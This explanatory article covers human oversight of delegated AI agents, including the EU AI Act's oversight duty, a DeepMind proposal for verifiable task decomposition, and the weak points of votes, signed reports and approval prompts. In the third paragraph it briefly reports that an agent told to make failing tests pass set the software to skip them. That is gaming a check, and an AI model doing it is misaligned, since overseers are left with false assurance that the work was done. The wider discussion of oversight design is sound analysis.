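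Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing the systems can understand their limits, guard against relying on them too much, and override or stop them. Under an amendment described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the Act's high-risk duties apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for systems built into products that EU safety law already covers.

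### Designing the task around the check

Tomašev and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, propose dealing with the problem before the work begins. Their scheme for "intelligent delegation" covers a task from start to finish, including choosing an agent, reassigning work that goes badly, and recording who was responsible. Its most relevant rule, "contract-first decomposition", is that a delegator hands over a task only if somebody can verify the outcome precisely, and otherwise keeps dividing the task until each part can be verified.

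For the flooded kitchen, "repair the damage" might become three requirements: the pipe must hold 6 bar for an hour, the cables must pass an insulation test, and the wall's moisture reading must be below a certain level. The owner could then check the three results from abroad. But she doesn't know which tests to demand, so she needs an expert to write them. If the plumber writes them, he can choose ones he is sure to pass. An agent can also pass a test without doing the work, as one of the Reddit users found when an agent told to make failing tests pass set the software to skip them.

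The whole can also be faulty when every part is sound. The plastic pipe that breaks the house's earth connection could still pass its pressure test, and the cables could pass their own tests, so somebody has to think of testing the plumbing and wiring together.

When the delegator can't verify a result directly, Tomašev and colleagues suggest using a trusted third party, a cryptographic proof or a vote among several agents. A proof can establish that an agent ran the agreed program on the agreed data, but not that the program was right for the job. A vote helps if the voters make different mistakes. If three agents are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time. If all three run on the same underlying model and fail together, the majority is right only 80% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues warn elsewhere about depending on too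 few models.

Long chains of delegation are also hard to oversee because the person at the top can't inspect everyone below. In the proposed scheme, each agent checks the one it hired and passes a signed report upwards. If five such reports are each accurate 95% of the time, independently, all five are accurate only 77% of the time. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose that at certain points an agent either accept liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask for fresh authority. Each agent could also pass on only part of its own permissions. Ibrahim and Li have built a system that enforces this restriction, and they support it with formal proofs and speed tests on large artificial data sets. Those tests concern whether the software applies the limits, not whether people set good ones.

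People who receive too many requests for approval start granting them without thought, so the scheme from Tomašev and colleagues would let routine, reversible steps go ahead but require a justification or manual intervention when the stakes or the uncertainty are high. Only 0.8% of the actions Anthropic sampled from its customers' agents appeared to be irreversible. At that rate, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask eight times in 1,000 actions. But it would have to recognise those actions beforehand, and a reversible mistake can still do lasting harm if nobody notices it.

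Tomašev and colleagues report no experiments, and they offer their additions to existing software protocols only as illustrations. It remains untested whether most valuable tasks can be divided into parts with precise tests, and whether requiring a justification makes people think or merely becomes a formality. They also ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee without too much fatigue or too many errors. Much of the scheme's human oversight depends on that number, but they do not estimate it.
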